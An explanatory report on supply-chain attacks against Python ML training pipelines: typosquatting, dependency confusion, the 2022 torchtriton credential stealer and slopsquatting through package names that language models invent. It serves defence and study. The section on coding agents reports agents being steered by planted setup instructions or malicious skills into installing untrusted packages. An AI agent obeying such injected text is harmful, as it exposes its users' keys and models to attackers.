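# Malicious Python packages and the theft of cloud and model-hub credentials from training pipelines

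## How Python packages reach a training job

A Python package is a bundle of reusable code that a programmer can install with one command. Programs that train machine-learning models consist largely of packages, most of which come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository that Python installers use by default. An attacker who gets harmful code into a package can run it on other people's machines. Machines that build software or train models are attractive targets because they hold keys to cloud accounts and tokens for publishing software and models. According to Real Python's October 2026 tutorial *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits*, the theft is possible because some package code runs at installation or whenever Python starts, and because keys are often stored where that code can read them.

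Hugging Face's *Training with Jobs* gives a typical script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Hugging Face runs a model hub, a service that stores and distributes models and datasets, and also rents out machines for training. The script names two training libraries at the top, `trl` and `peft`, which an installer called uv fetches before the script starts. The script then loads a dataset, trains a small language model and pushes the result to the hub, using a hub token that the developer supplies to the job as `HF_TOKEN`. If the developer adds a third package that is a credential stealer, malware that collects secrets from a machine and sends them to an attacker, uv installs it with the others. The training still finishes and the model appears on the hub as usual, but the attacker now has a token that can overwrite the model.

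The third package is hypothetical, but the rest is how such a job normally works. Hugging Face deletes the job's files when the job ends, so the script has to push the model before then, and it needs the token to do so. Wiping the machine afterwards does not protect a token that a package has already sent elsewhere.

### PyPI and the files on it

Anyone can open an account on PyPI and publish. According to PyPI's *Common questions*, an uploader needs a verified email address and two-factor authentication. On PyPI, a "project" is a name, a "release" is one version of the project, and each release consists of one or more files. A project's owners and maintainers can all upload releases, but only owners can add collaborators or delete anything. Uploaders usually authenticate with a publishing token, which lets whoever holds it upload new releases. A token can cover a single project or every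 project that the account can publish to. PyPI recommends the narrowest possible scope for tokens in automated systems, and prefers Trusted Publishing, which needs no stored token.

PyPI also refuses a new project if its name matches a module in Python's standard library, looks confusingly like the name of an existing project, or is on the administrators' list of forbidden names. That list includes `requirements.txt` because people who mean to install from a file of that name often leave out part of the command, and would otherwise install whatever package a stranger had uploaded under that name. These checks cover only accounts and names, and nobody at PyPI reads the code before people can install it. Reading it all would be hard because users create some 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* of April 2026. PyPI depends on outside security researchers to scan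 uploads and report malware.

PyPI never lets anyone reuse a filename, even after the file is deleted, so an attacker who has taken over a genuine project cannot replace the contents of a file that users already trust. The attacker has to upload a new file, normally under a new version number, and wait for installers to select it.

Package files come in two formats. A wheel is a pre-built package file that, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats*, contains exactly the files an installer needs to copy. A source distribution is an archive of raw source code, from which an installer must first build a wheel by running a build program that the archive specifies. pip, the standard Python installer, looks for a wheel and uses the source distribution if it finds none. Building a source distribution runs code supplied by the package, so an attacker can use one to run malicious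 code during installation. Unpacking a wheel runs none of the package's code, but that code runs as soon as a program imports the package, or earlier if the wheel contains a startup hook, a file that makes Python run code whenever the interpreter starts. Each wheel also lists its files with a cryptographic hash of each. These hashes protect against a damaged download but not against an attacker who built the wheel, because the attacker's files will match them.

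### From a short list to a full set of packages

Developers usually list only a few of the packages their program needs. These are direct dependencies. The installer also adds indirect dependencies, which are packages that other packages require. Astral's *Resolution*, part of the documentation for uv, defines resolution as turning a list of requirements into a list of package versions that satisfy them.

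In this invented example, a developer's requirements file has two lines: `tunekit>=2.0`, which accepts version 2.0 or later, and `datashelf`, which accepts any version.

| Package | Who requires it, and which versions | Versions on PyPI | Installed | Did the user name it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tunekit | the user: 2.0 or later | 2.0, 2.1 | 2.1 | yes |
| datashelf | the user: any | 5.1, 5.2 | 5.2 | yes |
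| hubwire | tunekit: 1.0 or later; datashelf: 1.4 or later, but below 2.0 | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | 1.6 | no |
| logleaf | tunekit: 3.0 or later, but below 4.0 | 3.3, 4.0 | 3.3 | no |
| binpress | datashelf: 0.9 or later | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.1 | no |
| tinyclock | hubwire and logleaf: 1.0 or later | 1.0, 1.7 | 1.7 | no |

The installer starts with the newest tunekit, reads its requirements, and tries the newest hubwire, 2.0. It then finds that datashelf requires a hubwire version below 2.0, so it goes back and chooses 1.6. pip's *Dependency Resolution* calls this backtracking. The installer ends up installing six packages, four of which the user never named. Real dependency graphs are similar. In an example from Astral's documentation, a single line requesting the web framework Flask resolves to seven packages.

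If an attacker gains control of tinyclock and publishes version 1.8, the next fresh installation will include it, even though nobody has changed the requirements file and the developer may never have heard of tinyclock. A malicious hubwire 1.7 would also be installed, but version 2.1 would be excluded by the upper limit that datashelf's developers set, presumably for compatibility.

Both pip and uv prefer the newest version that the ranges allow. In early 2026 attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a tool that applications use to send requests to language models. Users downloaded those releases more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. PyPI compared this with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute and concluded that 40 to 50% of installs were taking the latest version. The estimate is rough because the normal rate is an average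 over a whole week.

Fixing the versions of direct dependencies only partly helps. Google's *How to fine tune a LLM using Cloud Run Jobs*, a tutorial that builds a complete training pipeline, lists seven packages with an exact version for each. It doesn't list the packages those seven require, so pip chooses their versions again each time someone builds the image. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version and hash of every package.

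During dependency resolution, an installer may have to build a source distribution to get its list of dependencies before deciding whether to install it, as pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* explains. The package's build code can therefore run on the machine even if the installer then rejects that version.

### CI, runners and secrets

Installers give packages already on a machine, or in a lock file, priority over newer ones, so a developer's laptop may go months without picking up a bad release. Automated systems often start from a clean machine. One such system is continuous integration (CI), which tests, builds and publishes software. GitHub Actions is a widely used example. In GitHub's description, an event, such as a change to the code, triggers a workflow made up of jobs, and each job is made up of steps. All the steps in a job run on the same machine, called a runner. GitHub supplies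 a new virtual machine for every run. Organisations can also provide their own runners, which may not start clean.

Jobs often need secrets (passwords, keys or tokens) to log in to other services. GitHub's *Secrets* explains that an organisation can store a secret for all its repositories, one repository or one deployment environment, and that for an environment it can also require a reviewer's approval before a job gets access. A workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file mentions it, and the job then usually receives the secret as an environment variable, a named value that programs on the machine can read. GitHub blanks out secrets that appear in logs, but it does not guarantee that it catches every altered form, and blanking does not stop a program from reading the variable and sending it over the network.

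GitHub also withholds secrets from workflows triggered from a fork of the project, except for an automatic token for the repository itself. This prevents a stranger from exposing the project's keys by proposing a change that prints them. It does not stop a malicious package, which arrives during an ordinary run that the project's own developers started and that has access to the secrets. Giving a secret to only one step reduces the exposure somewhat, but the steps share a runner, so a package installed in an early step is still on the disk when a later step starts Python with the secret in its environment.

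Training jobs have nearly the same parts as CI jobs. Hugging Face describes a Job on its service as a command, a container image, a hardware choice and optional secrets, and it suggests using the same service to run CI.

### The stages of a training pipeline

A training pipeline usually begins by building a container image, a packaged file system that holds Python and all the installed packages, so that every machine in the job runs the same software. Later stages vary between organisations, but the credentials follow a fairly regular pattern.

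| Stage | What happens | Credentials it typically needs |
|---|---|---|
| Image build | An installer resolves the requirements; the build system stores the image in a registry | Permission to write to the image registry |
| Data loading | The job fetches the dataset and the starting model | A cloud storage key, or a hub token that can read |
| Training | A launcher starts the machines; the script trains the model and reports its progress | A cluster or cloud credential for the launcher; an experiment-tracker key for the script |
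| Evaluation | A script loads the saved model and scores it | Read access to the storage or hub; often the tracker key again |
| Upload | The job stores the finished model | Write access to a storage bucket, or a hub token that can write |

An experiment tracker is a service that records the settings and results of training runs; Weights & Biases is a common one.

What a malicious package can reach depends on which of these credentials are present when its code runs. In Google's tutorial, the developer attaches the hub token only when creating the training job, after the image is built, so code that a source distribution runs during the build would not find the token. The tutorial asks for a read-only token, so a thief could use it to download whatever its owner can see on the hub but could not change anything there. The finished model goes to a storage bucket, and the serving program loads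 it from there. Because the training job's cloud account has full control over the files in that bucket, malicious code in the job could replace the model that users later query. The tutorial does not report any such incident.

Other set-ups give package installation access to the training job's secrets. SkyPilot launches jobs on many different clouds, and its *Environment Variables and Secrets* states that a job's secrets are available to both its setup and run commands. In an example job file from Weights & Biases, the setup command installs the requirements and the secrets include the tracker key, so the installation can read a key that only the training needs.

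### Types of hub token

The hub token can give access to the models themselves. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types. A read token gives read access to every repository its owner can read, including private ones and those of the owner's organisations. A write token also allows changes to every repository its owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources its owner selects, such as one model in one organisation.

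If the developer in the opening example passed a write token to the fine-tuning job, the attacker can alter every model and dataset that the developer can, including an employer's. A fine-grained token for the new model alone would let the attacker tamper with only that model. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use and only fine-grained tokens in production. In July it made fine-grained tokens easier to create by introducing ready-made sets of permissions, including one for reading and one for CI (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). Organisations on its paid plans can refuse the broader tokens, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, the default policy accepts them.

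CI jobs may not need a stored token. Hugging Face's *GitHub Actions* still describes the older method, in which the developer saves a token with write permission as a GitHub secret. Since June 2026, a CI job can instead prove its identity and receive a short-lived token (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026).

### Two ways for malicious code to get in

An attacker can publish a new package and trick people into installing it. The attacker may give it a name easily mistaken for a real package's, which is known as typosquatting, or share a link to it and hope someone tries it. The attacker needs only a PyPI account, but each victim has to install the malicious package by name or use another package that depends on it.

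Attackers can also put malicious code into a new release of a genuine package. To do this, they must first steal a publishing token or break into the project's release process. Victims then don't have to make a mistake, because their installers fetch the release like any other, often as an indirect dependency. This happened to LiteLLM for the second time in October 2026. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) reported that a malicious release was downloaded about 49,000 times and that the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials within hours.

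PyPI stated in its April 2026 report that most malware on the index is deceptive and published as new packages, but it gave no figures for the split. The statement refers to the number of malicious packages, which is a poor guide to the number of people affected because a new package starts with no users, while LiteLLM has 15 to 20 million installs a week.

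## Look-alike and invented package names

An attacker who publishes a new package has to get its name into a victim's install command or requirements file. Most such names imitate one the victim already trusts. *AgentGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting these imitations, groups them by whether the attacker changes a name's letters (lexical), structure (syntactic) or meaning (semantic).

Lexical imitation is typosquatting in the narrow sense. The attacker drops a letter, doubles it, swaps it with its neighbour, or replaces it with one that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard. Syntactic imitation keeps the words but changes their order or separators, so `python-nmap` becomes `nmap-python`. Semantic imitation may use a synonym, such as `bzip` for `bz2file`. Attackers also add a word like "sdk" or "utils" to a well-known brand, producing a name the brand's owner could easily have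 chosen.

Developers also sometimes ask pip for a package whose real version exists only in npm, the JavaScript registry, or for a module that already comes with Python. If someone has registered that name on PyPI, pip installs their package. All of these attacks depend on a person or program asking for the wrong name, unlike dependency confusion, where the name is right but the installer fetches the package from the wrong place.

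### Edit distance

The usual way to measure how alike two names are is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. A program works it out from the beginnings of the names. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one name and the first j characters of the other, then d(i, j) is the smallest of:

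- d(i−1, j) + 1, for a deletion
- d(i, j−1) + 1, for an insertion
- d(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two latest characters differ

The starting values are d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, because turning a name into nothing takes one deletion per character.

The misspelling `torhc` is a Levenshtein distance of 2 from `torch`, the package name of the training library PyTorch. The first three letters match, but turning "ch" into "hc" takes two substitutions, even though the typist made only one mistake, swapping two letters.

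| Name | Compared with | Edits | Distance | What the second name is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `torch` | `torhc` | replace c with h, and h with c | 2 | an invented example |
| `deepseek` | `deepseeek` | insert e | 1 | a malicious package |
| `huggingface-hub` | `huggingface-hubs` | insert s | 1 | probably a security test |
| `huggingface` | `extra-huggingface` | insert six characters | 6 | a malicious package |
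| `vllm` | `llm` | delete v | 1 | a genuine, separate tool |

The last two rows are hard to catch by edit distance. Six edits can turn `torch` into any other five-letter name, so a detector that allowed a distance of six would flag a large part of PyPI. A limit of one misses `extra-huggingface` and still flags `llm`, a command-line program for using language models, as an imitation of `vllm`, which serves them.

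Harmless packages with similar names are very common. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) found 27,622 pairs of PyPI packages with names one edit apart and 849,972 pairs three edits apart. About 41% of packages had a name within three edits of another package's. On npm, *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) counted about 326,000 pairs one edit apart. Short names are bound to resemble each other, so the study looked separately at names of ten characters or more. Most of the pairs it examined in that group were harmless too. Some had similar names by coincidence, and others were honest copies or packages that did similar things.

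### What PyPI checks when someone registers a name

PyPI normalises package names before comparing them, converting capitals to lower case and any run of hyphens, underscores and full stops to a single hyphen. `HuggingFace_Hub`, `huggingface.hub` and `huggingface-hub` therefore refer to the same project, and nobody can register one of them as a separate package.

For new projects, PyPI adds a stricter comparison that ignores separators, treats l, i and 1 as the same character, and does the same with o and 0. This blocks `huggingfacehub` and `t0rch` but not `huggingface-hubs`, which has an extra letter. OSV's *MAL-2024-10727* (2024), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, records that someone published a package under that name. The package sent the machine's name, the username and a file path to its author, probably as part of a security test.

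Neither these comparisons nor PyPI's bans on particular names cover names that add a word to a familiar one. A simple ban on added words would also block genuine packages such as `langchain-huggingface`, which connects two AI libraries and whose name has the same form as `extra-huggingface`.

### How many people install the wrong package

In the best-known experiment, Tschacher uploaded 214 packages to PyPI, npm and the Ruby registry for his bachelor's thesis (*typosquatting package managers*, 2016). Some had misspelled names he thought up himself, and others had the names of standard-library modules. Edit-distance algorithms generated 166 of the names, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. Each package ran a small program during installation that reported to a university server.

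Reports came from 17,289 unique internet addresses, 15,221 of them through PyPI, and at least 43.6% of the addresses had run the program with administrator rights. The packages imitated general software and did no damage, but an attacker could have taken over those machines. The figure is much better evidence than a download count because it reflects where the code ran, though the number of addresses only roughly matches the number of machines.

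Installations averaged 92 per package, but `urllib2` alone had 3,929 in almost two weeks, equal to about a quarter of the PyPI total. This was hardly a typing error, since `urllib2` was a module in Python's standard library at the time. People who tried to install it had the right name but did not need a package. PyPI now bans standard-library names to prevent this mistake, so the 2016 total is a poor guide to what the same experiment would catch today.

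Tschacher also collected past install commands from 1,454 machines and looked for package names that nobody had registered. Users of 89 machines had tried to install `scikit`, presumably meaning the machine-learning library scikit-learn. An attacker could use such a list to choose which names to register.

### Tools that detect look-alikes

Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues (2020), in *SpellBound*, built a tool, also known as TypoGard, that warns developers before they install a suspicious package. They first tried plain edit distance and gave it up because it produced an enormous number of matches. Their tool instead flags a package if it has fewer than 15,000 downloads a week and its name differs from a more popular one in one of six ways:

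- a repeated character
- one missing character
- two neighbouring characters swapped
- the words in a different order
- a character replaced by one nearby on the keyboard or similar in appearance
- a version number added at the end

Of the 221,041 packages on PyPI in February 2020, 1,241 met one of these conditions. Replaced characters accounted for 533 and missing characters for 412. The tool would have given a warning for about 0.5% of PyPI downloads, counting dependencies as well.

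The tool gives few warnings, and as a result it recognised only about 60% of past attacks that npm's security team had classed as typosquatting. Taylor and colleagues argue that many of the names it missed, such as `bwffer-xor` for `buffer-xor`, are typos that people are unlikely to make. Kaplan and Qian (2021), in *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries*, credit the tool with 99.4% accuracy. A tool can be that accurate and still miss many attacks, because nearly all installations are harmless and a tool that rarely warns will be right about nearly all of them. None of the tool's six conditions would catch `extra-huggingface`.

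The tool found `loadsh`, an imitation of the popular npm package `lodash`. It contained an outdated copy of the original with a known vulnerability, but no malicious code. Because 63 other packages depended on it, their users installed the wrong package without mistyping anything.

*ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025), a newer system, tries to account for meaning as well as spelling. It represents each name as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that names with related parts end up close together. On 1,239 known cases of package confusion, edit distance recognised 80% and the embeddings 90%. *ConfuGuard* then checks details such as the package's description, its maintainers and whether it serves a different purpose from the package it resembles.

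These extra checks matter because name matching alone is unreliable. When the researchers examined 601 packages that an earlier detector had flagged but that were not known malware, they judged 77% to be harmless. They report a false-positive rate of 13% for their own system on older data. In three months of use across six registries, including PyPI and Hugging Face, analysts processed 1,561 of the system's alerts and confirmed 301 as threats. Of those, only 63 were malware, while another 230 had deceptive names but no malicious code yet. The analysts' database labels the remaining 1,260 alerts as false positives, mainly because nobody had reviewed the less obvious ones.

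Counting a package as a threat before it does anything harmful is debatable, but a scan of the first release would miss malware added later. In 32 of 240 earlier npm attacks (13.3%), the malware arrived at least five days after the package first appeared.

### Names that coding models invent

Language models can also give developers a wrong name, because they sometimes write code that uses a plausible package nobody has published. If an attacker registers that name, the next person to follow the same advice installs the attacker's code. In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park credits Seth Larson with the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

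Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of invented package names. They gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from install commands in the answers, and asked each model which packages its code or the original task needed. Then they compared the names with complete lists from PyPI and npm.

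Of 2.23 million packages recommended by language models, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Only 7% of the output included an explicit install command, so users would have seen most of the invented names only after asking a further question.

The invented names often recurred. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times on the same model. The name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Names that recur are the useful ones to an attacker, who can ask the model a question, register the package name it invents and expect other users to get the same recommendation.

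Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer ones on the same prompts in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, or 4.4% to 6.0% for Python alone. The best of the five did about as well as the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, at 3.6%. DeepSeek's open model no longer did much worse than the commercial ones.

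The comparison is rough, despite the shared prompts, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements (the lines in which a program loads a package) and did not ask the follow-up questions. Import names are unreliable because they can differ from package names. A Python program loads scikit-learn with `import sklearn`, for example, so a correct program can appear to use a package called `sklearn`. Earlier versions of the paper counted many such names as invented. Correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

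The test found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 of them for PyPI. An attacker who registers one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once. PyPI's rules block some of these registrations. Churilov sent PyPI's security team an earlier, somewhat longer list, and the team replied that an outsider could still register 41 of the names, about a third of those for PyPI.

Models also often fail to notice when the user has the wrong package name. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models requests that could not be met, including some to use packages that do not exist. The models caught misspellings of real names 86% of the time, but when a name was fictional and looked normal, they wrote code for it 94% of the time. On nonexistent dependencies and features in general, the smallest models failed 88% of the time, and the largest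 still failed 61% of the time.

Looking up a package name before installing it catches an invented name only until somebody registers it. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the wrong names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality look-alikes of well-known projects. Two of them were `faiss` and `haystack`. The genuine packages are `faiss-cpu`, for searching large collections of embeddings, and `haystack-ai`, for building applications on language models. A low-quality look-alike is not necessarily malicious, but a malicious one would also pass a check that the name exists.

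### Coding agents

Coding agents can run commands as well as write code, so they can look up package names and test their code. In 2025, Park compared ordinary models with the agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. The agents invented about half as many names as the ordinary models. Cursor, which had live search tools, invented the fewest but still made some up. The agents attempted only ten tasks, chosen because the ordinary models had done worst on them, and they ran on models that are now old. The result supports the idea that lookups help, but it is weak evidence of how often today's agents invent names.

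An agent may also install a malicious package by following instructions in a document. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), researchers put misleading installation instructions in project documentation. The agents were somewhat cautious about deceptive names but installed packages from untrusted registries almost every time. The same models recognised the attacks when asked to check for them. A short security prompt and a program that verified names, sources and versions before installation together prevented most of the failures. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that an attacker can steer an agent towards a chosen package name through a malicious "skill", a set of instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task.

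Invented names can also spread by accident through skills. *slopsquatting ai package hallucination attacks*, from the security company Aikido, describes an npm package name, `react-codeshift`, that a model apparently made by combining the names of two real JavaScript tools. The name first appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written skills, and agents then tried to run it. An Aikido researcher registered it in January 2026 before an attacker could, so the harm remained hypothetical.

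### Whether attackers use invented names

There is much less evidence of attacks than of invented names. In November 2026 Churilov checked 2,282 names that the five models had invented in April. People had since registered 25 of them, 22 on PyPI and three on npm. One of the npm packages contained malware. The study did not inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, ten of them on PyPI.

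The study's list of names shared by all five models was accidentally public for about six months, and attackers do not seem to have rushed to use it. The groups were small, though, so the comparison could reliably have detected only a large rise in the share of names registered, from about 1% to about 10%.

Park cites `ccxt-mexc-futures`, a malicious PyPI package, as a real case of slopsquatting. But the name also imitates `ccxt`, a cryptocurrency trading library, by adding words to it, and an attacker could have thought of it without a model. This ambiguity is hard to avoid because models and attackers both create names by recombining familiar parts.

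The clearest demonstration with an AI-related name used a harmless package. Bar Lanyado noticed that language models repeatedly recommended installing `huggingface-cli`, although no package of that name existed. The `huggingface-cli` command came with the `huggingface_hub` package. Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that he published an empty package under the name in January 2024, and that it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

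The 30,000 downloads represent fewer than 30,000 deceived developers, because downloads also come from services that copy the whole index, programs that scan every new package, and automated builds that fetch the same file repeatedly. Taylor and colleagues cite an estimate by npm's creators that a package can have up to 50 downloads a day without any developer installing it. At that rate, three months of automated traffic would come to about 4,500 downloads. The estimate is several years old and for another registry, but it suggests that many of the 30,000 were real installations.

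### Malicious packages with AI-related names

Download counts for actual malware are usually much smaller, and automated traffic can make up most of them. In January 2025, when DeepSeek's new model was in the news, someone uploaded `deepseeek` and `deepseekai` to PyPI. They posed as software for connecting to DeepSeek's models, not as training libraries or model-serving tools. Both collected environment variables, where training jobs commonly keep their keys and hub tokens. Positive Technologies, the security company that reported them, counted 222 downloads, of which 186 came from web browsers and other tools that do not install packages. The remaining 36 came from pip or programs that copy the index, so at most 36 were normal installations, and the company named no victims.

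In May 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found three packages disguised as a software development kit from Alibaba AI Labs. According to OffSeq's *Malicious attack method on hosted ML models now targets PyPI*, the attacker had hidden a credential stealer in PyTorch model files bundled with the packages. The stealer collected information about the machine and the contents of `.gitconfig`, a settings file that usually holds a developer's name and email address. The targets were probably developers in China. The packages were downloaded more than 1,500 times in less than a day, but the theft could happen only on machines that loaded the model files, and there is no public count of those.

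The most recent of the three cases, `extra-huggingface`, appeared in June 2026. OSV's *MAL-2026-6489* (2026) describes it as a remote-access program that took commands from an attacker's server, could restart itself after a reboot and stole data, including browser data. The package's description claimed an educational purpose. The record lists no download count or victims. The only file it lists is a Windows wheel, which pip would not install on the Linux machines that most training jobs use. A developer's Windows computer was the more likely target, and a hub token saved there would give an attacker the same access as one stolen from a training job.

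## Compromised indirect dependencies

A developer can spell every package name correctly and still install malware, because the installer also fetches indirect dependencies. In the earlier tunekit and datashelf example, four of the six packages were indirect dependencies. An attacker can publish a malicious release of a genuine dependency, or use dependency confusion, in which the installer takes the attacker's package from one index instead of the intended package with the same name on another.

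### How installers choose between indexes

An index is a server that lists packages for installers to fetch. PyPI is the default, and many organisations add a private index for code they do not want to publish. AI projects often have another reason to add one. Stufft (2023) explained in *PEP 708*, a proposed standard for Python packaging, that wheel labels could not fully describe which graphics processors a build supported. Projects with several hardware-specific builds, such as PyTorch, therefore ran their own indexes alongside PyPI.

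In pip, the option `--index-url` replaces PyPI with another index, while `--extra-index-url` adds an index and keeps PyPI. When there are several indexes, pip works roughly as follows, according to Stufft:

1. It lists every file for the package on all the indexes.
2. If the user has supplied hashes, it drops files that do not match them.
3. It drops files that do not suit the machine or its Python version.
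4. It picks the best of the remaining files, whichever index they came from.

When pip selects the "best" match for a requirement, it mainly looks for the highest version number. PyPA, which maintains pip, states in *pip install* that no location has priority. If two indexes offer the same version, pip treats the copies as interchangeable.

Suppose a laboratory keeps a package called `fernloader` on its private index, where the latest version is 2.1, and its machines use that index together with PyPI. An attacker who learns the name can register it on PyPI and upload version 99.0. When pip next installs `fernloader` on a clean machine, it chooses the attacker's package because 99.0 is the higher version.

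The installer uv would select version 2.1. According to Astral's *Package indexes*, uv searches indexes in order, with PyPI last, and by default considers only the versions on the first index that has the package. Users can choose either of two other strategies, both with "unsafe" in their names. The table shows what each strategy would do with `fernloader`.

| Installer and strategy | The job needs 2.0 or later | The job needs 3.0 or later | The private index no longer has the package |
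|---|---|---|---|
| pip | attacker's 99.0 | attacker's 99.0 | attacker's 99.0 |
| uv, `first-index` (default) | genuine 2.1 | error | attacker's 99.0 |
| uv, `unsafe-first-match` | genuine 2.1 | attacker's 99.0 | attacker's 99.0 |
| uv, `unsafe-best-match` | attacker's 99.0 | attacker's 99.0 | attacker's 99.0 |

The last column shows a weakness in uv's default behavior. When an index returns "not found" for a package, uv moves on to the next index, and users cannot turn this off. A developer can prevent this by pinning the package to one index in the project's settings.

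*PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024), a draft proposing shared terms for developers, calls pip's method "version priority" and uv's "index priority". The draft's definition of index priority is looser than uv's default because it lets an installer move to the next index when no version on the first one meets the requirement, as `unsafe-first-match` does in the table. An installer could therefore offer index priority and still install the attacker's `fernloader` for a job that needs version 3.0.

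Index priority can also make users miss security fixes, because if the private index holds an old copy of a public package, they keep getting that copy after PyPI has a newer one. The same command can also behave differently in pip and uv, since uv accepts pip's `--extra-index-url` option but searches the extra index before PyPI.

### Birsan's demonstration

The security researcher Alex Birsan made this attack widely known in February 2021. He showed that uploading a package to a public registry under the name of a company's internal package could often get code to run inside the company's network (Willison, 2021). The method worked with the standard installers for Python, JavaScript and Ruby. CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack* lists Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Netflix and Tesla among the companies affected. They and others paid Birsan more than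 $130,000 in bug bounties. The work was a demonstration against general software, and the harm was only potential.

There was no single fix. According to CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in a catalogue of such incidents, organisations corrected their own repositories and builds one at a time. In pip, they could do this by replacing `--extra-index-url` with `--index-url`, but their private index then had to supply every package they needed.

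The risk in pip was on record before Birsan's work. Brabban retested it in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url* and found that it still existed. The public vulnerability list includes it with a 2018 number and a severity of 7.8 out of 10, but pip's maintainers declined to change the behaviour. Sarahan partly supports their position, arguing that merging indexes is not unsafe in itself and works well when all of them are equally trustworthy, as with several copies of one index. But the usual combination is a private index and PyPI, where anyone can publish, so the indexes are rarely equally trustworthy in the set-ups that Birsan attacked.

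### The PyTorch nightly builds of December 2022

The best-known case in AI involved PyTorch, the training library. Besides its stable releases, PyTorch publishes "nightly" builds of its latest development code. In December 2022, the nightly builds for Linux required a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch kept on its own nightly index. Someone registered the unclaimed name on PyPI and uploaded a version with added code that stole data.

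PyTorch learned of the malicious package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December and published a warning the next day (PyTorch, 2022). Anyone who had used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December had to assume that the package had been installed too. These users had asked for `torch`, spelled it correctly and used PyTorch's official index. The stable releases were not affected.

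PyTorch said that pip chose the wrong package because PyPI "takes precedence" over other indexes. According to pip's documentation, however, pip gives no index priority and compares version numbers. The attacker's package presumably had the higher version number, although PyTorch's statement does not include it. Listing the indexes in another order would therefore not have protected anyone who used pip.

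The package contained a program that collected:

- the machine's name, the username, the current folder and the addresses of the machine's name servers
- all environment variables
- two system files, one of which lists the machine's user accounts
- the user's Git settings and everything in the folder that normally holds SSH keys, which give access to other machines and code repositories
- up to 1,000 other files from the user's home folder

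The malware skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, which would exclude most models and datasets but few keys. It then sent the data it had collected to a server the attacker controlled. On a training machine, the environment variables alone could include a hub token and cloud keys.

The program ran only when other code imported Triton, which `torchtriton` supplied, so installing the package alone did not cause the theft. PyTorch did not import Triton by default, but some users of the nightly builds probably did, because PyTorch's new compiler used it to generate code for graphics processors. In the forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a participant cited TorchDynamo, part of that compiler, as an important reason for trying the nightly builds.

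*Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* (2022), by the security company Wiz, reports more than 3,000 downloads before the package was removed. There is no public count of the machines that ran the program. According to Wiz, the uploader later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Outsiders cannot verify the deletion, and a harmless test would not have needed SSH keys. Neither Wiz nor PyTorch reports that anyone used the private data the program took.

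PyTorch told users to uninstall `torchtriton` and the three main PyTorch packages, empty pip's cache so that it would not reinstall a saved copy, and install a newer build. It also published a command that searched for the malicious program. Removing the program does not protect keys it has already sent out, so anyone whose machine had run it also needed to replace those keys.

PyTorch withdrew the nightly builds that required `torchtriton`, renamed the dependency `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package on PyPI to keep others from taking the new name. It also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the old name. Doing the same for `torchtriton` beforehand, by registering a dummy package, would have been a simple way to prevent the attack. This defence is less convenient for a company with hundreds of internal packages, because each registration makes a name public.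 Stufft also warns that an index may refuse generic names or forbid people from reserving names they do not use.

### The failure of PEP 708

Stufft proposed PEP 708 less than two months after the PyTorch incident. Under the proposal, an installer that found the same package name on several remote indexes would stop with an error unless it had evidence that the packages belonged to the same project. The operator of an index could provide this evidence by declaring that a package there "tracks" one on another index, which would suit an index that copies PyPI or adds builds for particular hardware. A project's owner could also list "alternate locations" for the project, but an installer would trust the list only if all the locations agreed.

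Requiring both indexes to agree would have blocked the `torchtriton` attack. The attacker could have listed PyTorch's index as an alternate location on PyPI, but PyTorch's index would not have listed the attacker's package in return, so installation would have failed without exposing any keys. Registering the name would still have broken every installation until someone resolved the conflict. Stufft acknowledged this and recommended that installers also let users say which index a package should come from.

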